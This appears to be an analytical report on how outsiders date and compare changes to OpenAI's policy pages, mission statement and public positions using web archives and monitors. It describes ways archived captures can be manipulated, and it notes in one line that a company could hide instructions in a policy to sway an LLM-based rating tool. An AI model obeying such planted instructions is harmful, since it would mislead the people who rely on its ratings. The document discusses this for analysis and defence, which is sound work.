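A capture should look the same each time someone opens it. To test this, Aturban and colleagues took 16,627 captures from 17 archives and replayed each one 39 times over about 14 months. After each replay, they computed one fingerprint for the whole page, including its images and scripts but excluding the banners and rewritten links they expected to vary. 88% of the captures produced more than one fingerprint, and 16% produced a new one every time. Among the Wayback Machine's captures, 92% produced more than one.

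These numbers are less worrying for anyone who cares about wording, because one different image was enough to change the fingerprint. The most common kind of change was in which files the page loaded. An archived page of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, picks one of three banner pictures at random. Other changes came from files that timed out or from new replay software. The researchers caused a few changes themselves by opening the pages. When they opened a 2014 page with a missing photograph, the Wayback Machine fetched the photograph from the live web, and it was in place the next day. The study still shows that a fingerprint of a replayed page cannot prove that the capture is unaltered. It doesn't report how often the main text changed, which would be more useful here.

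An archived page may also behave differently because browsers change. WARC files record what a server sent, and *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) explains that running the same scripts later, in a newer browser, may not reproduce what the page originally did. Better software can also make old captures replay properly. The Internet Archive had stored the files for CNN homepages saved from November 2016, but the pages failed to replay properly for about four years, until it upgraded the Wayback Machine.

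Outsiders can also change a replay on purpose. In *Rewriting History* (2017), Lerner, Kohno and Roesner altered a headline and images on a 2011 capture of the Reuters homepage. The old page relied on a file from a domain that nobody owned any more, so they bought the domain and supplied new content without breaking into the archive. The Internet Archive responded with security headers that tell browsers not to load material from outside the archive.

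Kirchner and colleagues found in 2025 that all eight archives they studied were open to some form of manipulation by the owner of the captured site. In seven of them, including the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, an owner could prepare a page so that its capture would display differently later. archive.today was the exception because it removes scripts. The Japanese archive Megalodon fixed the weakness during the study, but only in its normal viewing mode.

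A publisher could also recognize an archive's crawler and send it a special version of the page. This is harder to detect than a prepared script because the saved code contains no trace of the other version. Targeting a crawler this way is easiest when the archive uses few crawler addresses and hardest with archive.today, which keeps changing its addresses. Matching captures of a disputed sentence from the Wayback Machine and archive.today are therefore stronger evidence than two matching captures from either archive alone.

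### Exclusions and the Internet Archive's troubles since 2024

Site owners can ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages from the Wayback Machine, which can hide old captures as well as prevent new ones. The Wayback Machine's website normally displays a notice for an excluded address, but its automated lookup returns the same empty result whether the archive never saved a page or the page is currently inaccessible.

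Owners can also list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore it. None of the eight archives followed the file when Kirchner and colleagues asked them to save pages. To be sure of blocking a crawler, an owner has to refuse its requests at the server.

More news publishers are trying to block the Internet Archive because they fear that AI companies will collect their articles from it. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes Robert Hahn of The Guardian, who called the Archive's API an "obvious place" for AI businesses to extract content. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* reports that Hahn considered the Wayback Machine itself "less risky". Fortune (2026) reported that 241 sites were blocking the Archive's crawler by April 2026. Reddit had blocked it the year before. In June,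 Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reported 340 local outlets alone. If these counts rest on robots.txt files, they may overstate how many pages the Archive is losing.

Techdirt reports that the Internet Archive has tried to reassure publishers by restricting bulk downloads and working with Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, to monitor bots. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University and a co-author of the CNN study, described the archives to reporters as "good guys" caught up in the reaction against companies "like OpenAI". The Next Web reprinted his remarks in *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine*. The blocks named in these reports are on news sites and Reddit, so they don't directly affect captures of OpenAI's pages, but they make it harder to preserve press articles that quote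 OpenAI's old wording.

In October 2024, attackers stole a database of 31 million login credentials from the Internet Archive and defaced its front page. Kirchner and colleagues mention the attack but do not report any damage to captures.

A larger gap in the record opened in May 2025. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, found that captures of 100 news homepages fell by 87% between May and October. Gizmodo reported that the Wayback Machine had 1.2 million captures of those pages from January 1 to May 15, but 148,628 from May 17 to October 1, a period of almost the same length. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* reported that government sites were also affected. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, blamed "a breakdown in some specific archiving projects" and said that some captures existed but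 were not yet in the index. A gap on the calendar for mid-2025 may therefore be temporary, and researchers who found no captures from that period should check again.

The effect depended on how often the archive had been saving a page. Captures of CNN's homepage fell from 34,524 to 1,903 (Mashable, 2025), which still left about a dozen a day. For a page saved once a week, the same proportional drop would leave gaps of about four months between captures, and someone using them to date an edit could only place it within one of those gaps.

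### Captures of OpenAI's own pages

Researchers have apparently not published any measurement of how well archives capture openai.com, so it is unclear whether the 2025 breakdown affected captures of the site. The closest evidence covers websites in general. *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) reports that the Wayback Machine often saves homepages but is more likely to miss the pages beneath them, particularly on less popular sites. *PixelConfig* attributes missing pages partly to crawlers that favor popular sites because they discover pages through links.

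OpenAI's main policy pages should be fairly well archived, since the site is popular and many other pages link to them. Help articles, system card PDFs and pages with few links to them are at greater risk of gaps. Anyone can check a page by listing its captures in the archive's index and looking at their dates, status codes and lengths. If a page has few captures, readers can save the current text with Save Page Now or archive.today, but only before OpenAI changes it.

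## How outsiders compare versions and date a change

To compare two sound captures of a page, a researcher extracts the policy text from each, normalizes it (removes differences that don't affect the wording), computes a diff, judges whether the remaining differences matter, and works out the bracket, the interval within which OpenAI made the change. Programs can do the first three steps well if someone sets them up carefully. But automatic monitors have reported edits to OpenAI's policies that changed nothing, and in October 2025 human readers mistakenly thought they had found a ban.

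### Extracting and normalizing the text

A saved web page holds much more than the policy, including menus, a footer and links to other posts. Open Terms Archive has a well-documented way of removing this material. For each document, a contributor writes a short "declaration" with the page's address and the part of the page that holds the terms. The software then works through these steps, according to Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*:

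1. It fetches the page and stores the whole of it as a snapshot.
2. It selects the part that holds the terms.
3. It removes leftovers within that part, such as ads and navigation links.
4. It filters out details that change often for no legal reason, such as tracking codes in links and relative dates.
5. It compares the result with the last version and records a new one if they differ.

Open Terms Archive's *Declaring terms* gives examples of what goes wrong without this cleaning. Reddit's user agreement began with a string of document titles from a drop-down menu. A hidden line, "goglobalwithtwitterbanner," appeared under the title of Twitter's terms. In another document, invisible links turned clauses 1 and 2 into clauses 2 and 5, so a careless reader could have concluded that the company had deleted three clauses.

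Normalizing should also cover typography. Software can convert curly quotation marks to straight ones and reduce repeated spaces to one before it compares anything.

Filtering can destroy evidence, though. The earlier version of OpenAI's help page on its November 2026 rules had the line "Updated: 23 days ago", and the later version had "Updated: 22 hours ago". A monitor that left this line in would send a false alarm every day. But anyone who knows when the later version was captured can subtract 22 hours and date OpenAI's last edit quite closely. Filtering out link addresses can also hide a change, because if a policy incorporates another document by linking to it, a new address may mean new rules. Open Terms Archive reduces the risk by keeping the full snapshots, so it can correct a filter later and extract the text again.

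### Computing the diff

A diff program looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them. The program reports every other word of the old text as deleted and every other word of the new text as added. The same OpenAI help page provides a short example, from before and after the rules took effect:

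- **Old:** take effect on November 20, 2026; until then, the previous version remains in effect
- **New:** took effect on November 20, 2026. You can read the previous version

Without punctuation, the old line has 14 words and the new one has 12. Their longest common subsequence is the eight words "effect on November 20 2026 the previous version." The program therefore reports six deletions ("take," "until," "then," "remains," "in" and the second "effect") and four additions ("took," "You," "can" and "read").

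To find the subsequence, the program fills in a table. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. L is zero if i or j is zero. The other entries follow two rules:

- If old word i and new word j are the same, L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1.
- If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1).

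The last entry, L(14, 12), is 8. The program traces back through the table to recover the words themselves. The number of changed words is the sum of the two lengths minus twice the common length, or 14 + 12 − 16 = 10.

A program that works this way compares only the words, not what they refer to. In the example, it treats "the previous version" as unchanged, although before November 20 the phrase meant the rules then in force and afterwards it meant rules that had been replaced.

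A diff also handles moved text badly. It matches only words that appear in the same order in both versions, so a paragraph that OpenAI moves up the page usually counts as one deletion and one addition. This makes a diff little help after a complete reorganization like that of January 2024. Checking each clause of the old text for a counterpart in the new one works better in such cases, and would have exposed the missing military ban.

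### False alarms

ConductAtlas, the commercial service that monitors policy pages, computes a fingerprint of each document every day. If the fingerprint has changed, it runs a diff to confirm that the change is substantive before recording a new version, according to its *How the archive is captured and verified*. In practice, many changes that aren't substantive still pass this check.

On July 26, 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) logged two modified sentences in OpenAI's usage policies. The only difference was that four apostrophes in the changelog had changed from straight to curly, three in "We've" and one in "we'll." They were hard to spot because the software compares whole sentences and had treated a general rule, the list of banned uses and most of the changelog as a single sentence. ConductAtlas noted that it had found no material change. Normalizing the apostrophes before comparing the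 versions would have prevented the log entry.

ConductAtlas logged five changes to OpenAI's usage policies page between May 11, when it began monitoring the page, and July 29. By its own descriptions, at least four of them affected only punctuation, the page header or the language menu. The July 29 entry, for example, reported that the language menu and header had changed but the policy had not. The number of changes a monitor logs is therefore a poor measure of how often OpenAI changes its rules.

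A false alarm in September was more misleading because it included an interpretation of the change. ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had "revised" the system card for its model GPT-5.5, removing links to two safety publications and shifting the emphasis away from "specific prior security incidents." Only the page's title and a "Keep reading" list of recent posts at the bottom had changed. OpenAI had published a new post on September 3, and the oldest of the three links had dropped off the list.

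The report was also wrong about one of the two links. The new version still listed a post about a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the old capture, a stray message about video playback had split the list into two "sentences," with the Hugging Face link in the second. The new capture didn't include the message, so the software treated the link as part of the first sentence and reported the second as removed. Someone who relied on the summary could have accused OpenAI of hiding a security incident.

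The page that ConductAtlas monitored is also only an introduction to the system card, which opens from a link in a separate window. OpenAI could revise the card without changing that page.

### The ban that readers found in October 2025

OpenAI changed the wording in its usage policies of October 29, 2025, but readers overestimated what the change meant. The new text prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Many users posted on X that ChatGPT would no longer give legal advice, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that some lawyers celebrated what they took for an outright ban.

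One error was to think the rule governed the model. Usage policies bind customers and need not change how a model answers. Bloomberg Government noted that ChatGPT still produced draft contracts on request. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told its clients that the tools would keep working the same way and that OpenAI was essentially trying to limit its liability.

The other error was to treat the restriction as new. OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, wrote that it was "not a new change to our terms" and that the model's behavior had not changed. CTV News compared the clause with the January 2025 policy, under which users already could not "perform or facilitate" certain activities that could significantly affect people's safety, and described the October update as a clarification. OpenAI's denial was fair about the substance, but the wording had changed,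 and a diff would have correctly shown that.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* checked the rumor against OpenAI's changelog and an archived copy, and noted that the log showed no recent change to how OpenAI handled sensitive topics. The conclusion was right, but the missing log entry is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI had left the end of the military ban out of the same log in 2024. Comparing the full text of the old and new versions is a better test of whether a rule is new.

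Web addresses often keep the words of an early headline, so they can provide a little evidence of edits. The address of the CTV story still contains the claim that ChatGPT "won't provide" medical or legal advice. CTV probably first published the story under a headline with that claim and then corrected it.

### Bracketing the date

When OpenAI gives no date for a change, outsiders can place it between the last archived capture of the old version and the first capture of the new one. For example, on its former diversity page, under the heading "What we believe," OpenAI described its "investment in diversity, equity, and inclusion" as ongoing and promised to keep working toward a "diverse, equitable, and inclusive organization." By mid-February 2025, the address led to a different page, about "building dynamic teams." Katsha (2025) reported in *OpenAI Removes Diversity Commitment Page From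 Its Website* that the new page mentioned people with "different backgrounds" but did not use the word "diversity."

TechCrunch, which first reported the change, found that the old page was available on January 22 and gone by January 27, according to Katsha. OpenAI could have made the change at any time in those five days, and the middle of the period is no more likely than either end. The date of the first news report would be a poor estimate because it was more than two weeks later.

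The length of the bracket affects which explanations are possible. President Trump took office on January 20, 2025 and immediately began issuing orders against diversity programs. A bracket that starts on January 22 places OpenAI's change after those first orders, which is consistent with a political motive but doesn't prove one. A researcher whose last copy of the old page was from September 7, 2024 would have had a 142-day bracket starting two months before the presidential election, and could not have said whether the change came before or after the election or the orders.

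A diff of the old and new pages would not help much, because they share few phrases. A search for "diversity" would find the main deletion but might miss others. The old page also described technical work to reduce harmful biases that AI systems learn, and Katsha does not mention that passage.

The dates a monitor displays are not always the ends of a bracket. ConductAtlas dates the two versions in its apostrophe report June 29 and July 26, but June 29 is when it first saved the older version. ConductAtlas says it checks every document daily and creates a new version only when something changes, so the old text was presumably still there on July 25, which makes the bracket about one day rather than 27.

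Dated copies outside the archives can also help. Databricks' copy of OpenAI's usage policies, for example, is a printout with the date "11/7/25" and the time 9:59 a.m. in the header. The date must mean November 7 rather than July 11, because the printout includes the changelog entry for October 29, 2025. It shows that the October text was online nine days after the date in OpenAI's log. The time comes from the clock of the computer that printed the page, so it may not be accurate to the minute.

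Two captures with different text show that OpenAI changed the page at least once between them, but not how many times. In June 2026 ConductAtlas published a timeline of four changes to OpenAI's privacy policy within one week. Someone with only weekly captures would have seen them as a single edit. If OpenAI changed a sentence and then restored it between two captures, the diff would show neither edit.

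### The chance of missing a version

The chance of missing a short-lived version depends on how often someone saves the page. If captures happen at random, averaging r per day, and a version stays online for d days, the chance that no capture records it is e^(−rd). This follows from dividing the d days into n very short, equal slices. Each slice has about an rd/n chance of containing a capture, so the chance that none does is about (1 − rd/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rd) as the slices get shorter.

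A text that was online for two hours was up for 2/24 of a day, or about 0.083 days. If captures happen at random times and average one a day, the chance of missing the text is e^(−0.083), or about 92%. Many monitors instead check at fixed intervals, which makes them less likely to miss texts that stay up longer. If the interval is longer than the time the text is online, the chance of missing it is one minus the time online divided by the interval. Otherwise it is zero.

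| Time online | Random captures, one a day on average | Fixed check once a day | Fixed checks twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 92% | 92% | 83% |
| 12 hours | 61% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 day | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 days | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Random capture times also widen brackets. If an archive captures a page at random times, r times a day on average, the average time between the last capture and an edit is 1/r days, and the average time between the edit and the next capture is also 1/r days, so the average bracket is 2/r days. For a page captured once a week on average, that is two weeks, compared with one week if the captures were evenly spaced.

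Real captures are irregular but not fully random. The Narrative Map's *Methodology*, which describes a tool for tracing edits to news articles, notes that the Wayback Machine may save a major breaking story several times an hour and a quieter page once a month. Captures that bunch together leave longer gaps elsewhere, so the formula is probably too optimistic for OpenAI's less popular pages. It also assumes that every capture succeeds, but some archived pages are error pages or have missing text.

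### Who watches OpenAI's pages

Outsiders monitored website policies long before ChatGPT. In 2009 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was running TOSBack, which tracked 44 policy documents and highlighted changes with a diff (Willison, *TOSBack*). The people and projects that now watch OpenAI differ widely in what they cover and how often they check.

Reporters have publicized several of the edits, but they seldom check pages on a schedule. They are more likely to notice a change if they already have an interest in the rule, as The Intercept had in the military ban. An obscure help page may not get the same attention.

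Individual watchers often notice changes to OpenAI's products first. Tibor Blaho, an engineer, posts on X about new features and wording found in the code of OpenAI's websites and apps. Such posts appear quickly, but they cover only what one person finds interesting and are not a complete record.

Other watchers save successive copies to git, a version-control program that stores each state of a set of files and can compare any two. SourcePulse's *chatgpt-source-watch by 0xdevalias* describes a project that does this with the code ChatGPT's website sends to browsers. Someone has to start each download by hand with the browser's developer tools. Starlog points out that the method cannot detect changes on OpenAI's servers, such as a new model or new hidden instructions. The project tracks ChatGPT's own site, so it is of little use for policy pages.

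Git makes it easy to compare texts, but its dates don't prove when a text appeared, because whoever saves a version can give it any date. Willison did this openly with the mission statements from OpenAI's tax returns, having an AI coding tool "fake the commit dates" so that the revision history would match the years of the filings. A reader who finds an unfamiliar collection of old policies in git needs other evidence of when each version was online.

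The Midas Project, which concentrates on safety promises, says it is a nonprofit founded in early 2024 and that most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that the group's Watchtower dashboard tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. A diff can establish that a policy changed, but identifying a violation requires a judgment about the company's conduct, which companies often dispute. Because the group also campaigns against the practices it records, readers have reason to check the wording it quotes against a capture of the page, which is usually easy.

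Open Terms Archive, ConductAtlas and Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) run larger automatic collections. The Harvard lab released its Transparency Hub, a searchable collection of company policies, in March 2026.

| Collection | Coverage | Checks | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Terms Archive, volunteer collection | 141 documents from 48 AI services | Twice a day, from London | September 26, 2023 to December 1, 2025 |
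| Open Terms Archive, University of Bremen collection | 56 documents from 12 AI services | Twice a day, from Bremen | Since November 11, 2025 |
| ConductAtlas | 838 documents from more than 360 companies and other bodies | Daily | Since May 11, 2026 for OpenAI's usage policies |
| Applied Social Media Lab, Transparency Hub | More than 20,000 documents from over 300 companies | Automatic, no stated interval | Released March 2026 |

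The document counts are not comparable, because Harvard's total probably includes many old versions of the same policy. The lab describes the collection as terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines, so a researcher interested in OpenAI's safety framework or system cards would probably have to look elsewhere.

Open Terms Archive has the most useful record for recent years, because its two collections together cover more than three years with two checks a day. The checks run from Europe, so the collections may contain European versions of some texts. The collections also need constant upkeep. Open Terms Archive's *Declarations maintenance* lists three ways tracking can fail: the page moves or the company blocks access, the software can no longer find the terms on the page, or the versions fill up with noise. In the first two cases no new versions appear, so the record can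 look as if nobody has edited the policy.

Outsiders can check a page often and still miss what changed. The volunteer collection was already running when OpenAI removed the military ban, but Open Terms Archive's memo on the rewrite did not mention the deletion.

Some monitors now use language models to assess policy text. ConductAtlas has Anthropic's Claude models rate the severity of each clause, and acknowledges that unusual documents can produce errors. ToS Watch is a free service whose developer, writing as eric-mc2, describes it in *Terms of Service Tracker*. It takes its copies from the Wayback Machine, computes the diffs and has Claude rate their significance, so it misses any version the Wayback Machine didn't save. The developer notes that a company could put instructions to the model in its policy to influence the rating, but considers this unlikely.

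ConductAtlas also started too late to help with the changes of 2024 and 2025, and it earns its money from subscribers who pay for alerts, so it has little reason to suppress trivial ones. It does show the before and after text beside many of its summaries, which lets readers catch mistakes such as the one about the Hugging Face link.

A researcher can't establish from these collections alone that an edit was silent, and also has to look for an announcement elsewhere. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) tried to do this for policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok from the last five months of 2025. The study searched news reports, company announcements and user forums to find out when and how each platform had told its users. It suggests keeping test accounts in future to collect emails and in-app notices, which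 archives of public pages don't contain.

Outsiders can also look for policy changes by testing the models instead of reading the policy text. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built AI Watchman, which repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records which requests they refuse (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They applied it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's content-moderation tool and the Chinese model DeepSeek, and found evidence that it can detect policy changes that companies have not announced. A shift in refusals does not show that anyone edited a page, since it could come from a new version of the model. But a similar record for legal and medical questions would have been the most direct way to check the October 2025 rumor, which was about what ChatGPT would answer.

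## Changes to the mission, values and public positions

Besides its rules for customers, OpenAI has reworded its statements about itself, including its mission, its advice to governments and the qualities it looks for in employees. Changes to the mission are the easiest to track because the nonprofit's tax returns record each year's wording.

### The mission statement from 2016 to 2024

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the statement in nine tax returns, each with the one before. In the 2016 version, OpenAI's goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way would probably do the most good for everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It also wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread its benefits widely and evenly, and share OpenAI's plans and capabilities openly.

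| Tax year | What OpenAI changed | Safety wording in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First version | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2017 | Nothing | Same |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about belonging to "a larger community" and sharing plans and capabilities openly | Same |
| 2019 | Nothing | Same |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" after "humanity"; changed "We think" to "OpenAI believes" | Same |
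| 2021 | Changed "digital intelligence" to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and "most likely to benefit" to "benefits" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | Added "safely"; changed "the companys" to "our" | "safely benefits humanity," plus the 2021 wording |
| 2023 | Nothing | Same |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole statement with one sentence | None |

That makes five edits, although Gioino (2026) counted six in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The article lists six versions, which have only five changes between them. The edits also differ greatly in size, as OpenAI altered a handful of words in 2020 but rewrote nearly every clause in 2021.

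Some of the edits match changes in what OpenAI was doing. It dropped the sentence on openness from its tax return for 2018. That same year it published its Charter, in which it wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future." In the return for 2021, it stopped describing its aim as helping the world build safe AI and wrote that it would develop and deploy the technology itself. It had a product to sell by then, since *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) dates its first product to about 2020.

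### The deletion of "safely"

OpenAI did remove the word "safely," as Gioino's headline also announced, but the word had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier return as the article states. The phrase "safe AI technology" had appeared in all eight. The headline understates the edit, which removed every reference to safety from the statement.

The new sentence gives OpenAI's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." OpenAI had used almost the same sentence in its Charter since 2018. According to an April 2025 open letter from the coalition Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's articles of incorporation already contained similar wording.

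For more than six years, OpenAI gave the public one mission statement and the IRS another. On November 13, 2024, Altman signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true to the best of his knowledge. The form still had the long statement, including "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." Six weeks later, in its post on corporate structure, OpenAI described that phrase as a goal from its early days and wrote that it had "rephrased" the mission in 2019, though the new wording was already in the Charter a year earlier. OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from January, has another variant, in which the mission is to ensure that "artificial intelligence benefits everyone."

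The 2024 return ended the mismatch, and OpenAI may simply have wanted the same wording everywhere, but the return used only part of the public text. In the Charter, the sentence after the mission promises an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" directly. The post on corporate structure adds a plan to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI." OpenAI left both out of the return. Lack of space is unlikely to be the reason, since the statement shrank from 63 words to 13.

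OpenAI's return for 2024 still refers to safety elsewhere. Its account of the year's work mentions AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a passage about the Safety and Security Committee, which the nonprofit set up in May 2024. OpenAI must have written that passage for this return, because it describes new events. If OpenAI had been trying to remove the word "safely" from the form, it would probably have noticed it one page later.

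In the same edit, OpenAI dropped the phrase about financial return, which had been in the statement since 2016. The phrase is not in the Charter either. Altman signed the 2024 tax return on November 17, 2025, a few weeks after the restructuring, which made it easier for investors to hold ordinary shares in the company. Although the return covers 2024, it uses the nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation, and reports significant changes to its governing documents. The dates of the two signatures place the edit between November 2024 and November 2025, so it could easily have been part of the restructuring. Dropping the phrase about financial return fits what changed at OpenAI in that period more closely than dropping the word "safely" does.

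### Whether the deletion matters

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the new wording while reviewing the 2024 return. Ebrahim thinks it signals that OpenAI now prioritizes profits over product safety, and points out that the company faces several lawsuits alleging that its products caused harm.

Ebrahim's more practical argument is that outsiders will find it hard to hold either board accountable for safety if neither the foundation nor the company mentions it in its mission, because the mission is what a nonprofit's board has to uphold. The boards are also badly placed to check each other, because all but one of the directors sit on both.

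The agreement with California's attorney general addresses some of this. As Ebrahim acknowledges, it gives the foundation's safety committee powers that could include halting a release. It also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The Charter also helps, because it has a section on long-term safety and Delaware made its use a condition of the restructuring.

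But the rule for directors makes the wording of the mission more important, because they must now decide safety questions by a sentence that doesn't mention safety. The sentence still covers the worst cases, since AGI that caused a disaster would not benefit all of humanity. For smaller harms, "benefits" leaves directors more room than "safely benefits" to accept a risk to some people in order to benefit many others.

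Ebrahim's argument is stronger on accountability than on priorities. OpenAI had been describing its mission to the public in nearly the same words since 2018, so the appearance of those words in a tax return is weak evidence of whether its priorities changed in 2025. The return does show that OpenAI had a chance to include safety in the short version of its mission and did not.

OpenAI does not seem to have explained the edit. Gioino writes that the company "addressed the changes" and quotes its remark about having "rephrased our mission." But that remark is about 2019 and comes from the December 2024 post. OpenAI published the post almost eleven months before Altman signed the return, so the remark can't be a reply to criticism of the return.

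### Why a public filing can go unnoticed

OpenAI disclosed the new statement in a signed and dated document, but Willison and Gioino did not write about it until February 2026, about three months after the signature. Ebrahim said that few non-specialist outlets had reported the deletion.

The layout of Form 990 is part of the reason. The first page shows this year's revenue and expenses beside last year's, so readers can easily see changes. It doesn't show last year's mission. Nonprofits must report on the form whether they have started new programs or significantly changed their governing documents, but the form has no box to tick for a reworded mission.

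ProPublica's free database of nonprofits' tax filings is the usual place to read the returns. Its *Openai Inc* page lists all nine years with extracted figures for income, assets and pay, but it does not show the mission statements, so a reader has to open the returns and compare them. The big automatic monitors would not have caught the change, because they collect companies' terms and policies rather than tax returns.

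The edit is closest to the second degree of disclosure, a new date with no note. Calling it a "silent edit" is still harsh, since the old return stays on file.

### The core values on the careers page

In autumn 2023 OpenAI replaced all the "Core values" on its careers page. The Internet Archive's capture of September 25 lists six: Audacious, Thoughtful, Unpretentious, Impact-driven, Collaborative and Growth-oriented. When Semafor reported the change on October 12, the page listed five: AGI focus, Intense and scrappy, Scale, Make something people love, and Team spirit.

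The Independent's *ChatGPT creator quietly changes core values from ‘thoughtful’ to ‘scrappy’* (2023) also uses an archived copy to date the edit, placing it between September 25 and October 16. Semafor's article narrows the window from 21 days to 17. The Independent credits Business Insider with spotting the change, while Semafor presented its own article as a scoop.

Both outlets asked OpenAI for comment, but neither had received a reply when it published. Neither mentions an announcement or a note on the page, so OpenAI apparently gave no notice of the edit, as with the later removal of the diversity page.

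OpenAI's old and new values don't match item by item, although The Independent's headline pairs "thoughtful" with "scrappy." The new "Team spirit" is fairly close to the old "Collaborative," but no new value corresponds to "Thoughtful." The old values were all adjectives for a kind of person. Most of the new ones describe what the company wants to achieve, so an applicant could learn more about OpenAI's plans from them.

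The biggest change was the new first item, "AGI focus," in which OpenAI committed itself to building "safe, beneficial AGI" and said that anything that doesn't help with this is "out of scope." AGI had been the subject of the Charter for five years, but OpenAI had not previously told job applicants that it had no interest in anything else. The edit is weak evidence of a turn away from caution, because although OpenAI removed "thoughtful," it included the word "safe" in the first sentence of the new list.

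### The line on "politically unbiased" AI

On Monday, January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI released a new draft of its Economic Blueprint, a set of proposals for US policy on AI. TechCrunch noticed that the draft lacked a sentence from an earlier version. Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, quotes the missing wording: AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default."

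An OpenAI spokesperson said the edit was part of an effort to "streamline" the document. They said the point about objectivity also appeared in other OpenAI documents, including the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave.

Palazzolo had independently recorded the old wording for The Information in *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy* (2025), reporting that the blueprint wanted models to be "politically unbiased by default" while leaving users free to choose their own preferences. Meta had just relaxed its moderation of posts, and Palazzolo asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whether OpenAI would follow. Lehane pointed to the blueprint's section on letting users personalize their AI tools and compared AI to Spotify, where listeners pick what they want to hear. He said OpenAI tries to make its systems neutral, "but there's a subjective nature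 to that."

A copy of the blueprint with January 13 in its file name has the shorter text. In it, OpenAI makes three points under "On preferences", none of them about political bias: people should be able to personalize their tools, government and industry should teach them how, and users should be responsible for what they do with AI.

It is unclear from these dates whether the public ever saw the original line. Lehane gave the interview on the Friday before the release, so Palazzolo may have worked from an advance copy. If the line appeared only in advance copies, OpenAI revised a draft before publishing it, as companies often do. If the line was online, it was probably there for only a few hours on the Monday, and an archive that saved the file once a day on average would more likely than not have missed it. Xinhua calls the blueprint "recently published" and the earlier text an "original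 draft," which would fit either possibility.

A wish to "streamline" a long document is a weak explanation for cutting one short sentence from it. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had trimmed other passages in the same revision, but Xinhua mentions no others. The second half of the answer is stronger, because a company with a separate document on how its models should behave doesn't need to repeat the point in a paper on economic policy.

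Xinhua also reports that allies of Trump, including Elon Musk and David Sacks, the incoming White House adviser on AI, had accused chatbots of censoring conservative views, and that Sacks had called ChatGPT "programmed to be woke." This makes a political motive plausible, but it is unclear what the motive was. Sacks would presumably have welcomed a promise of unbiased AI, so it would be strange for OpenAI to delete one to please him. OpenAI may instead have wanted to avoid setting a standard that critics could quote whenever ChatGPT gave an answer they disliked. Lehane's remark about subjectivity fits that guess, but nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

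OpenAI (2025) calls the blueprint a "living document" in the post that introduced it. In a note at the bottom of the post, dated February 20, 2025, OpenAI explains that it had added proposals on training workers for AI. The post has no note about the January deletion, five weeks earlier, although OpenAI would have had nothing to log if it removed the text before publication.

### The Charter and the principles of 2026

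*Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, was openly a new post and not an edit. The post and the Charter share a mission, but they differ on much else:

| Subject | Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of AGI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No definition |
| OpenAI's first duty | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No counterpart |
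| Concentration of power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist it, and have democratic processes decide key questions about AI |
| A safer rival close to AGI | Stop competing with it and start assisting it | No counterpart |
| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe and spread it through the field | Make safe systems, and help society adapt to each new level of capability |
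| Publishing research | Publish less over time, but share more work on safety, policy and standards | No mention |
| Users' freedom | No mention | "very broad latitude," within limits on harm |
| The economy | No mention beyond sharing benefits broadly | Build "huge amounts of AI infrastructure"; governments may need new economic models |

Some of the differences are unsurprising after eight years. In 2018 OpenAI was a research lab without a product, so it had no reason to write about users. heise online describes an overall shift from long-term risks to the effects AI is already having on society, and suggests that the passages on power may be a response to political pressure.

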